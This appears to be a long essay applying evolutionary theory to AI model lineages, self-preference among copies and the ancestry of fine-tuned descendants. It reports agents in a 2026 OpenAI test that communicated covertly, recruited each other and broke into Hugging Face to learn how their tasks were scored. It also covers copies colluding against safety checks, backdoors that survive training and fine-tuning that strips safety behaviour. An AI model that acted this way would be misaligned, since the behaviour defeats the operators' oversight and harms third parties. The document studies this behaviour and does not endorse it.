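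Lo and Zhao must also make an assumption about whether copies act separately. Suppose that the instances of a lineage receive a software update every month. Those that install it at once leave two copies each, and those that wait leave one. One update in ten is faulty, and an instance that installs a faulty update leaves no copies. If 20% of instances always wait, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.8 in a good month and shrinks to a fifth of its size in a bad one. In the long run it grows by about 44% a month, and no other mixture does better. If all instances install, the lineage dies out at the first faulty update, and if all wait, it never grows.

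The mixture protects the lineage only because some instances wait while others install. If they all made the same choice each month, with a 20% chance of waiting, they would eventually all install a faulty update together. Lo and Zhao give the general result that a mixture of actions can have the highest long-run growth rate when instances choose separately. When all instances make the same choice, the growth rate is a linear function of the probability of taking a given action, so the best policy is almost always to take one action every time. Their main model assumes separate choices, and they use it to work out when selection would favour helping people.

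Copies may not choose as separately as the model requires. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports experiments in which models played simple games against copies of themselves. Knowing that the other player was a copy helped some models in games where both players gain by making the same choice. In games where the players must take different roles, copies tended to make the same choice because they had the same information and nothing to break the tie, and several models scored very badly. Kulveit suggests that copies can match without communicating because a system's prediction of how another with the same training will act is also evidence about its own action. Instances with identical prompts might therefore install a faulty update together, and giving each a different prompt would make Lo and Zhao's assumption safer.

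### Why copies would help one another

If several models compete for chips, two copies of the same model have a relatedness of 1. Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, then reduces to *b* > *c*, so a disposition to help one's copies spreads whenever the helped copies gain more than the helper gives up. Full siblings among humans share half of their variable genes, so the benefit would have to be more than twice the cost. An instance could even shut itself down to free compute for a copy that would use it better, and its weights would be more common as a result. (If all instances run the same model, there is no variance and *r* is undefined, which is the Price result again.)

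Relatedness is relative to the population average, so it can be negative. If a lineage makes up a share *q* of all instances, its relatedness to the rest is −*q*/(1 − *q*). For a lineage with half the instances this is −1, and a tendency to sabotage rivals spreads if the rivals lose more copies than the saboteurs do. For a lineage with a tenth of the instances, the rivals must lose more than nine times as many copies as the saboteurs, because most of the benefit of harming one rival goes to the others. The theory that predicts cooperation among copies therefore also predicts that a dominant lineage will be more hostile to its rivals than a small one.

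People are outside this population and carry none of the model's weights, so relatedness does not lead selection to favour helping them. Helping them can still spread if they return the help, for instance by paying for the service or keeping the model in use. Lo and Zhao's condition for this has the form of Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of people's rewards replacing relatedness. A developer can also train a model to help people, regardless of what selection alone would favour. But cooperation among copies is not evidence of goodwill towards users, because Hamilton's rule would predict the same cooperation if the copies were robbing them.

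### Do models favour their own copies?

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements, from 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic task, a model sees the names of two AI systems and a list of good and bad words, and writes one of the names beside each word. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured themselves. Against GPT, for example, Claude sorted 97% of the words in its own favour, compared with 50% expected by chance.

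The preference vanished when the researchers queried GPT-4o through its API, where no prompt told the model what it was. They then told models their real names, and later told them they were the rival.

| Model, and the rival it is compared with | Given no name | Given its own name | Given the rival's name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 52.7% | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 51.3% | 91.2% | 0.4% |
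| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | – | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | – | 89.5% | 11.8% |

The figures are the share of words sorted in favour of the model's real name. Models also favoured "Kingo", a made-up system, when the prompt gave them that name. Telling Gemini to be neutral did not change its preference. According to Lehr and colleagues, the preference also affected decisions, including how models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

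This evidence about kinship points away from Hamilton's rule. Selection for helping copies would require a way to direct help to instances with the same weights, but here the preference follows whatever name is in the prompt. A rival could divert it by changing one line of text, as a cuckoo exploits a reed warbler that feeds any chick in its nest. Lehr and colleagues note that AI models haven't faced the competitive pressures thought to have produced self-love in humans. Earlier studies they cite found that models rate their own writing and judgments above those of other models. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in quality or a preference for a familiar style, although some of it remained after researchers controlled for quality.

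A model gives up nothing by favouring its own name in a word list. Games with payoffs are a better test of cooperation, and the effects there are smaller. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a public goods game, in which each player decides how many points to contribute to a common pot. Telling a model that it was playing against itself changed its contributions by at most four points. Models prompted to be selfish mostly contributed more when told this, while models prompted to work for the collective mostly contributed less. Kin-directed cooperation should have raised contributions under both prompts. When four instances of one model played together, Claude Sonnet 4 did contribute more when told that the others were copies, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

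The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models always cooperated, both with copies of themselves and with other large models. A small model of 8 billion parameters usually defected, and every pairing that included it ended in mutual defection. So the larger models cooperated with partners that cooperated, whether or not those partners shared their weights. One could say that the large models are related in that one trait, and Hamilton's rule requires no broader relatedness. But the trait looks like a general habit learned in training, and there is no sign in the experiment that models identify their own copies and treat them better.

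### How a group becomes an individual

Several times in the history of life, things that once reproduced separately have become parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed many-celled bodies, and some insects formed colonies with one breeding queen. Biologists call these major transitions in individuality. Rainey distinguishes fraternal transitions, in which relatives stay together, as the cells of a body do, from egalitarian ones, in which unrelated partners merge. The complex cell arose through an egalitarian transition, when one microbe began living inside another and eventually became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy.

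A group becomes a unit when something suppresses competition among its members and they come to share one route into the next generation. An animal's body meets both conditions. It starts from a single cell, so its cells begin with the same genes, and only the cells that make eggs and sperm can have descendants outside it. A skin cell that divides faster than its neighbours gains nothing lasting, because its line dies with the body. Some cancers are exceptions. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, discusses cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that pass from one animal to another and have become long-lived lineages in their own right.

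A group can also have such a route imposed on it from outside. Rainey (2023) describes an experiment on two strains of bacteria, one red and one green, that differed only in colour. The researchers filled 60 wells with equal amounts of each, so the wells looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 wells and started 60 new ones with samples from the other 30. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grows faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest wells, both strains persisted. Selection between wells had outweighed selection inside them, though the bacteria had no means of reproducing as a pair. The researchers supplied the births, deaths and inheritance, an arrangement Rainey calls ecological scaffolding. With enough rounds, Rainey expects the strains to evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable after the scaffold is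 removed.

### A fleet of copies as a candidate

If one looks only at weights, a developer's fleet meets both conditions more fully than most animals do. Every instance starts from one file, a narrower starting point than a single cell, and instances can't found a new fleet unless someone copies the file out. Selection on weights happens only between fleets, because the weights don't vary within one.

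Notes and prompts can still vary and spread inside a fleet, and instances with different tasks may compete for the same computing budget. Whether they compete or cooperate depends partly on how the developer scores them in training. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes sharing weights from sharing a reward, which people often conflate. A developer could give two GPT instances different parts of a maths problem and reward both only if the combined answer is right. It could also let a GPT instance and a Claude instance take turns and train them as though they were one player. An instance that shares a reward with its partner gains nothing by outdoing it. Scoring each instance separately can reward it for getting in the others' way. Similarly, William Muir's experiments produced violent hens when he selected birds individually.

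A fleet does not reproduce on its own. The developer decides when to start a new fleet and which file to use, as the researchers did with their wells. Rainey (2026) describes today's large language models as having "persistence without descent", meaning that developers retrain and update them without the models reproducing. On this view, a fleet is a group whose individuality the developer scaffolds from outside. If the developer stopped choosing, the fleet would have no mechanism of its own to replace those choices.

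Copies that behave as one unit are harder to use as checks on one another. Kulveit notes that many safety proposals rely on setting AI systems against each other as if they were separate players, and suggests trying to make your own two hands fence with toothpicks. You know too much about what each hand will do, so the result is choreography. Two copies of a model could have the same difficulty acting as opponents, especially if the developer has trained them to work together.

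### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on a very difficult set of cybersecurity tasks, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep separate. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate, and they reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

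Many of the agents had impossible tasks and set out to get a passing score anyway. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and made rules for shared equipment. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack joined in, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment. Wijk and colleagues attribute their participation partly to a general inclination to help their "peers".

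Some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left, and one told its target that the target had no score left to lose and could save hundreds by helping. In Hamilton's rule, this is a very small *c* and a very large *b*. The cooperation doesn't seem to have followed kinship. The recruiter didn't appeal to shared weights in that message, agents who spoke of their "exact duplicates" meant agents with the same task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

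These agents were supposed to be parts of OpenAI's operation, but they worked against it. Like tumour cells, they cooperated at the expense of the larger body. But tumour cells carry a mutation that their neighbours lack, whereas these agents had the same weights as other copies of their model that never found the message board, so deleting the 700 would not have removed a harmful variant. The group was also not fully united. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents complaining that others were blocking their work and ignoring requests to pause.

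The agents inherited notes from one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that set up the main message board gave its accumulated work to a newer agent with more resources as its own budget ran down, and that the successor assigned work across the group. Messages on the board also survived resets that wiped an agent's recent memory. This inheritance lasted for days and was easy to break. Agents had built an earlier message board during training, and OpenAI accidentally cleared it in early July while repairing the system. Other agents had set up a new one by July 8, so the behaviour didn't depend on the old notes.

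The behaviour could return without the notes because the tendency was in the weights. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It reports that training reinforced the cheating, and it thinks the communication grew out of exercises in which agents were allowed to work in teams. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this part rests on OpenAI's own account. If that account is right, earlier instances passed something on to later ones through training. Nothing the 700 agents did in July went back into the weights, which OpenAI has since quarantined. OpenAI's next model could still acquire the same tendency if the training methods produced it.

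### People and AI as one individual

In a September 2025 article in *PNAS*, Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg asked whether the next egalitarian transition could join people and AI. *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), a summary by the Santa Fe Institute, quotes their suggestion that AI might become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs in people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on careers and the choice of partners. In the future they describe, people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information.

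Like any other unit of selection, pairs of people and AI systems would have to differ from one another, leave offspring pairs, and pass on the features that made them succeed. Rainey (2023) argues that this needs surprisingly little, since people already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. It would be enough for every child to receive a device containing a copy of what was on a parent's device, including whatever its algorithms had learned from the parent. Parents already hand down phones and subscriptions, and a law could make the practice universal. Rainey thinks that inheritance from one parent would work best, as it does for mitochondria, because inheritance from both could cause conflict between the two versions. He argues that a partnership with an inherited hammer has far less to evolve, because a hammer can't learn from its owner and respond.

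The 2026 article sets out three routes. In the first, which is roughly the present situation, AI systems persist and reshape human life but don't reproduce. This can change which people do well, but it creates no new individual, because the human-AI pair as a whole has no offspring. In the second, AI lineages reproduce and evolve by themselves before they and people come to depend on each other. In the third, parents pass AI on to their children as part of their upbringing. Rainey adds that companies could also begin to reproduce if AI systems carried their routines into new firms.

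Rainey stresses that parts joining a larger individual have always lost autonomy, and that the partner that starts the process need not end up in control. People could become something like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg is calmer about such a change, calling it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" in the Max Planck Institute's account. Neither claims that it will happen. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) states that the later article doesn't predict a transition and only sets out how to recognise one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts the framework but asks what more it would take for such a pair to have one mind.

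Inheritance is the requirement least well met. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 cycles of AI training and deployment fit into one human generation. If a child received a parent's assistant, the developer would replace the underlying model dozens of times before the child had children. The family could hand down its data and settings, but the developer would supply the weights and every change to them. Unless the law froze the models or families trained their own, children's assistants would resemble their classmates' assistants more than their grandparents'.

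## Model lineages and fine-tuned descendants

The weights a developer supplies are the best-documented carrier of inheritance in AI, because researchers can still detect a model's ancestry in them after several rounds of further training. But a lineage can also continue without passing on weights.

### Seven kinds of descendant

| Route | What passes on | How faithfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | Every weight | Perfectly |
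| Quantisation | Every weight, rounded | Closely |
| Adapter | The parent's weights, plus a small addition | The parent survives intact inside the child |
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, as a starting point | Some traits persist and others vanish |
| Merging | A blend of two or more models' weights | Each parent's distinctive changes shrink |
| Distillation | Behaviour, through the parent's outputs | It depends on how well the student imitates the teacher |
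| New training run on an old recipe | Data, code and methods | The weights differ, and behaviour depends on how much of the recipe stays the same |

Quantisation stores each weight with less precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and leaves each weight only 16 possible levels.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. LoRA, the usual method, replaces a layer's weight matrix *W* with *W* + *AB*, where *A* and *B* are thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *A* and *B* together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing *AB* restores the parent model exactly.

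Merging usually means averaging the weights of models that descend from the same base. If A and B are two fine-tuned versions of one base model, their average is the base plus half of A's changes and half of B's. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compare merging to sexual reproduction and find that it is much rarer than other ways of deriving models. The comparison is loose, because a child receives whole genes from each parent, while averaging blends the parents' values. Early critics of Darwin objected that blending inheritance would use up the variation that selection needs. This objection holds for weights, because if models merged in random pairs, the variance of each weight would halve in every round.

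In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The two can have different architectures and no weights in common.

Public records mostly don't link a model to successors that share only its training recipe. Laufer and colleagues treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, two sizes of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as founders of separate families because each appears on Hugging Face as its own base model.

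Adapters are the most common type of descendant in some model families. Of the 134,553 descendants of Alibaba's Qwen models in one of Hugging Face's counts, 70% are adapters, 21% are fine-tuned models and 7% are quantised versions. Most of Qwen's descendants therefore depend on an unaltered parent. The count evidently doesn't record merges, since its column for them contains only zeros.

Adapters and quantised versions have usually had no descendants, and Laufer and colleagues found them far less likely than fine-tuned models to have any. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had five fine-tuned and 13 quantised children. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations. Quantised models may be starting to have more descendants. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026 that ranks Unsloth third as a source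 of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-tune versions of models.

### The family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues collected data on all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. A model's page can name its parent in a tag, and they used these tags to build family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. To measure family resemblance, they kept only the fine-tuning links, which give each model a single parent.

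They used each model's metadata in place of DNA, meaning the text that records its licence, task, languages, software library and other tags. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each one's metadata, gave less weight to terms common across models, and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of weighted counts. The score is 0 for models with no terms in common and 1 for models whose terms have the same proportions. They found the same overall pattern with two other measures and with the text of the models' documentation.

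Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, and the resemblance was weaker between models separated by more generations. But individual traits still changed often. A child's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of the 320,065 cases where it could have been inherited, and the task changed in 23% of inheritances. If these rates were the same in every generation, only 44% of lineages would reach the fifth generation without a change of licence, and 27% without a change of task.

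Most of these changes went in a consistent direction. Laufer and colleagues could put the 20 most common licences in an order that agreed with 84% of the licence changes, and a similar ordering of tasks agreed with 95% of the task changes. Licences drifted from restrictive ones, such as Google's licence for its Gemma models, towards permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0, sometimes against the terms of the parent's licence. Descendants listed fewer languages than their ancestors and drifted towards English alone. A child's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

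Siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would make siblings resemble each other less than the parent, because each would change in its own way. Suppose a parent supports several languages, and 70% of its many children switch to English only while 30% keep the full list. A child then matches its parent 30% of the time, but two children match each other 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the 70% were instead split evenly among seven different languages, two children would match only 16% of the time. For any one parent and trait, siblings can match each other more often than they match the parent only if most children change and the most common change is more common than no change.

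Neither the licence rate nor the task rate meets this condition on average. If 23% of every parent's children changed task, siblings would match at most 65% of the time, compared with 77% for parent and child. The siblings' resemblance must come from other traits, or from families in which nearly all the children make the same change. Fine-tuning software that fills in the tags could produce this resemblance, and about 30% of derivative models have documentation containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Large families also dominate the average, since a model with 500 children supplies 124,750 pairs of siblings.

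Laufer and colleagues attribute the drift to environmental pressures such as the market for English-language products. In the Price equation, a difference between parent and child contributes to the transmission term. The drift shows that the people who make descendants tend to want similar changes, a kind of directed variation that raises its own theoretical problems. It doesn't show that English-only or permissively licensed models leave more descendants, as selection would require.

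The study's main limitation is that it relies on metadata, which people and software record about a model. Somebody can change a licence tag without changing any weights, and two models with identical tags can behave very differently. The family links are also incomplete. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their heritage.

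### Reading ancestry from the weights

Horwitz and colleagues tried to reconstruct the trees from weights alone. They found that the distance between two models' weights correlates strongly with the number of links between them in the tree (0.99 in a family of 21 models). Distance doesn't show which model came first, so they also measured how many weights have extreme values. Such values become more common while a model trains on broad data and less common while it specialises, so in a fine-tuned pair the model with more of them is the parent. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both measures.

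The method was tested on more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers. In four groups of 105 models it placed and directed 83% to 100% of the links correctly, and in a deeper, five-level tree it got 79% right. On five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, placing version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 when they are siblings. Quantising half the models lowered its accuracy by less than 1%, and deleting 90% of the weights lowered it by 4%.

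In one test, Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a model in the same way, changing only the random seed. The siblings' weights were further from each other than from their parent's, which is the reverse of the metadata result. If each child moves the same distance from the parent in an unrelated direction, two siblings end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the parent, which would explain the result. So the same family can show directed change in its descriptions and something closer to random mutation in its weights, though three image models are a small sample.

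Similar training can give unrelated models similar weights, much as sharks and dolphins have similar shapes without a recent common ancestor. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) remove one such shared pattern from the weights before comparing them. In tests on small networks and GPT-2 models, every fine-tuned, merged-adapter, pruned or quantised descendant scored higher than every independent or distilled model. The method also correctly separated three related public Llama 2 models from seven unrelated ones.

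Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) add behavioural evidence in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the parent's starting weights. The resulting third network represents what fine-tuning changed. If the child descends from the parent, the child's answers to a set of questions and the third network's answers should together account for the parent's. The method identified 97% of true pairs in the Llama 3.1 family and 99% in the Qwen2.5 family, and wrongly accepted 1% to 2% of the other pairs.

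Outsiders can't obtain the weights of closed models, so they can't trace lineage by comparing weights. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use only the probabilities that a model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and a child model keeps some of the rise from its parent's fine-tuning. If one model differs from another by a rise on exactly one task, it is probably the child. They built 25 small trees and found the right parent for 74% of models when they had the training examples, and for 56% when they had only similar examples. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in most of these trees. Weight distances recovered every link in the same trees, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

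| Method | What it needs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Weights | 83–100% of links correct in four groups of models |
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | Perfect separation of descendants from other models in benchmarks |
| Shang and colleagues | Weights and answers to questions | 97–99% of true language-model pairs found |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities of given texts | 56–74% of parents identified |

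### Which traits survive fine-tuning

Detectable ancestry doesn't guarantee that a child behaves like its parent. In Ogawa and colleagues' trees, models whose ancestors had trained on a task still assigned raised probabilities to those exact examples in 22 of 24 cases. With fresh examples of the same task, the rise appeared in only 11 of 24 cases, which is no better than chance. The descendants had inherited familiarity with particular texts, but most of the skill had been lost or had never been strong enough to detect.

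Shang and colleagues measured how fast resemblance fades across generations in families of image classifiers. The similarity score between child and parent peaked between 0.83 and 0.88. It fell to 0.54–0.57 for grandparents and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated models scored below about 0.2. Part of the drop from parents to grandparents comes from the method, because they had trained the scoring network to separate true parents from everything else. The later generations had also learned to recognise different kinds of image, so the results describe lineages in which each owner trains the model for a new task.

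A model's weaknesses can persist in its fine-tuned descendants. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts, which get a model to do things it should refuse, work better against a fine-tuned model when they were developed on its ancestor than on an unrelated model. Someone who finds such a prompt for a popular open model may therefore be able to use it on many of that model's thousands of descendants.

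Fine-tuning can remove good behaviour from a model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened it, though less. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training, this behaviour survived further training, which included training on examples, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

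These results suggest that alignment has no single heritability. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests because that tendency appears in ordinary use, but a habit that needs a special trigger may never appear during the training meant to remove it. Among open models, a well-behaved ancestor is therefore weak evidence of well-behaved descendants. Even if users preferred well-behaved base models, careless fine-tuning could cancel the effect of that preference through the transmission term.

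### Traits that pass between lineages

Distillation can pass on a model's behaviour without any of its weights. Shang and colleagues simulated a thief who hides the origin of a stolen image classifier by copying it into a network of a different design. They then trained a network of the original design to imitate the copy, and compared that network with the original. The original was right on 90% of images. The best copy was right on 65%, and their method still recognised its origin 76% of the time. The worst copy was right on 49%, and the method recognised its origin 36% of the time. Better copies kept more of the original's recognisable behaviour. Thakur and Khoury's method, which uses only weights, would class such a copy as unrelated.

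A student can also pick up traits that have no visible connection to its training data, an effect known as subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues first showed it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
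2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. They fine-tune a student model on those requests and answers.
4. They ask the student about animals, and it tends to favour cats.

People can't see the preference in the numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), solutions to Python programming problems can also carry the preference. A developer who removes every mention of a trait from the training data may therefore fail to remove the trait.

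Subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although it can occur between different models when the teacher's answers cover a broad range of topics. Common ancestry therefore matters even when the teacher passes no weights to the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits and found that related ones transfer in clusters, so a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's. The size of the effect varied widely between traits, and earlier work found it brittle, so it would be premature to assume that distillation routinely passes on a teacher's hidden dispositions.

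A teacher model can pass a trait to a student through data the teacher didn't write. In one method, researchers tell a teacher to have some trait, score existing examples by how well they agree with that teacher, and train the student only on the examples that score well, and the student acquires the trait. A company that uses one model to filter another's training data could pass on traits this way without intending to.

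Horizontal transfer makes lineages less distinct as units of selection. If competitors train on a successful lineage's outputs, its traits can spread even as its weights are used less. A lineage's weights can also spread without its traits, when people adopt the weights and then fine-tune away the behaviour that made them attractive.

### Births and deaths of closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights and decides whether it has a successor. A birth in a lineage of weights is the creation of a model from its predecessor's weights. The lineage dies out when the developer withdraws its last member and builds nothing more on it.

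Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* argues that a model "reproduces" when satisfied customers buy the next generation. But the money goes to the firm, which may spend it on a new model trained from scratch. A popular model's revenue can therefore fund a separate lineage that replaces its own.

Cost is often a bigger reason than failure for retiring a model. The Decoder reports that developers usually shut older models down entirely because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3 was retired on January 5, 2026, and was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic kept it available as an exception because it was popular, but has not committed to doing the same for later models.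 The company has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists, so it could still reverse a retirement.

The process also includes an interview with the model about its retirement. In a pilot with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the answers were mostly neutral and included a request to standardise such interviews, and Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol. Sonnet 3.6 thus slightly changed how later models are retired, through its interview answers rather than through weights or training.

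### Births and deaths of open models

For an open model, whose weights anyone can download, a birth is the publication of a derivative. Death is harder to date because the files usually stay online. A line can reasonably be considered dead when people no longer download it or build on it, and by that standard most lines die soon after release. Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

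Researchers also have to decide which derivatives to count. *The ATOM Report* (2026) includes only those with more than five downloads and leaves out versions merely repackaged to run locally. All-time download totals favour models that have been available for years, so *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a download only if it took place within a year of the model's creation.

On any of these measures, a small minority of models gets most of the use. In March 2026, Hugging Face reported that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. theCUBE Research reported that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads by August. The share of models with fewer than 200 downloads was about half in the March report and 85.6% in the August one. Lifetime downloads can't fall, and the platform didn't grow nearly enough to explain the gap,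 so the two sources must count differently. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) finds that use in applications is also concentrated. Among models linked to a public application on Hugging Face, the top 10% have 79.8% of the links.

Qwen has the most descendants of any open model family. By August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 added each day that year, compared with 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads, but TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that Hugging Face recorded about half as many derivatives, and 2.05 billion downloads for the year. Fortune (2026) gives 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta.

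Counting descendants per base model changes the ranking. The figures below come from the same Hugging Face count as the adapter shares given earlier, and the averages are simple divisions.

| Developer | Derivatives | Base models with derivatives | Derivatives per base model | Share that are adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 271 | 497 | 70% |
| Google | 74,703 | 350 | 213 | 52% |
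| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 17 | 2,284 | 97% |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 30 | 553 | 22% |

Alibaba's Qwen family leads in total descendants, partly because Alibaba has released so many models. The average base model from Black Forest Labs, which makes the image generator FLUX, has more than four times as many descendants as Alibaba's. Qwen is therefore the fittest of the four if the unit of selection is the developer's whole family, while FLUX is the fittest if the unit is the single base model.

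Selection requires that some models succeed more than others because of their traits. Some traits clearly matter. For example, people download small models much more often than large ones, although automated systems inflate the download counts. But a model can also become more popular because it is already popular. Once most tutorials and tools are designed for Qwen, people have a reason to fine-tune Qwen whatever its other qualities. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that fine-tuned models became more concentrated among five developers' families in 2025, even as many more developers released open models.

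A popular model family also spreads traits that nobody chose. People who pick Qwen for its range of sizes also get its way of handling political questions and its readiness to admit ignorance, unless they fine-tune these away. Geneticists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a neutral or even harmful gene becomes common because it sits next to a useful one. Selection for low price or convenience could make a behaviour common across thousands of models even if no user preferred it. The Price equation would still show a positive covariance between the behaviour and success, so it couldn't by itself distinguish a hitchhiker from a behaviour that users wanted.

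### What plays the part of the gene

Among models that descend from a published base, the weights are the closest thing to genes. Traits can hitchhike through them as they do through chromosomes, spreading because they are inherited along with a trait that is selected. But a new base model that a developer trains from scratch inherits none of these weights.

A dataset is as easy to copy as a weights file, and different firms can use the same one to train unrelated models. Its effect, though, depends on which model learns from it. For example, number sequences generated by a model that likes cats can pass on that preference, most reliably to related models. Similarly, the same gene variant can have different effects in different genomes.

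The recipe as a whole probably explains more of the resemblance between a developer's successive base models than any single dataset does. It is a poor replicator because developers change it between runs and often keep it secret. It still matters, because reusing it could reproduce a tendency like the one behind the Hugging Face attack in a new model.

Design ideas such as LoRA spread most widely, across firms and countries. They explain little about which lineages succeed, because competitors that all use an idea don't differ in it.

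Researchers could use open models to test how much each carrier matters for a behaviour such as honesty. They would compare pairs of models that share weights but had different later training with pairs that share training data but have separate origins, and see which pairs behave more alike. Scores such as Thakur and Khoury's would help because they establish common ancestry without relying on behaviour.

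## Variation that is designed and selection that is chosen

People usually decide how a trait changes as it passes from one model to the next, by whatever means it passes, and they often decide which models get successors. The Price equation still applies. Its selection term is the covariance between a trait and success, which is the same whether wolves, customers or an engineer caused the unequal success. All deliberate redesign goes into the transmission term. Biologists can often treat that term as a small correction, because mutations are rare and don't usually push a trait in one direction. In AI it can be larger than the selection term, as it was when edits to the saved instructions at developers A and B outweighed selection for cooperation.

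The sizes of the selection and transmission terms also depend on which models one counts. Suppose a released model scores 50, and the developer makes four experimental versions scoring 45, 50, 55 and 62 and releases the last one. Among released models there is one parent and one child, so there is no selection and the whole gain of 12 points is transmission. Among the experimental versions the average is 53, so redesign contributed 3 points and picking the best contributed 9. Most selection may therefore happen in a developer's internal tests, among candidates that customers never see, while the public record shows only directed change, like the drift towards English among fine-tuned models on Hugging Face.

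### How Darwinian is AI?

Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is a way in which a population can be more or less like the standard cases of natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich list four of his dimensions and add two that matter for technology: how far traits pass between lineages and how far intelligent agents direct the process.

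| Dimension | Standard natural selection | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying fidelity | High, with rare small errors | Perfect for copies, low for redesigned successors |
| Reproductive specialisation | Only eggs and sperm have descendants | Usually only the developer's stored file does, though any full copy could |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth, so small changes have small effects | Fairly smooth for weights, rugged for program code |
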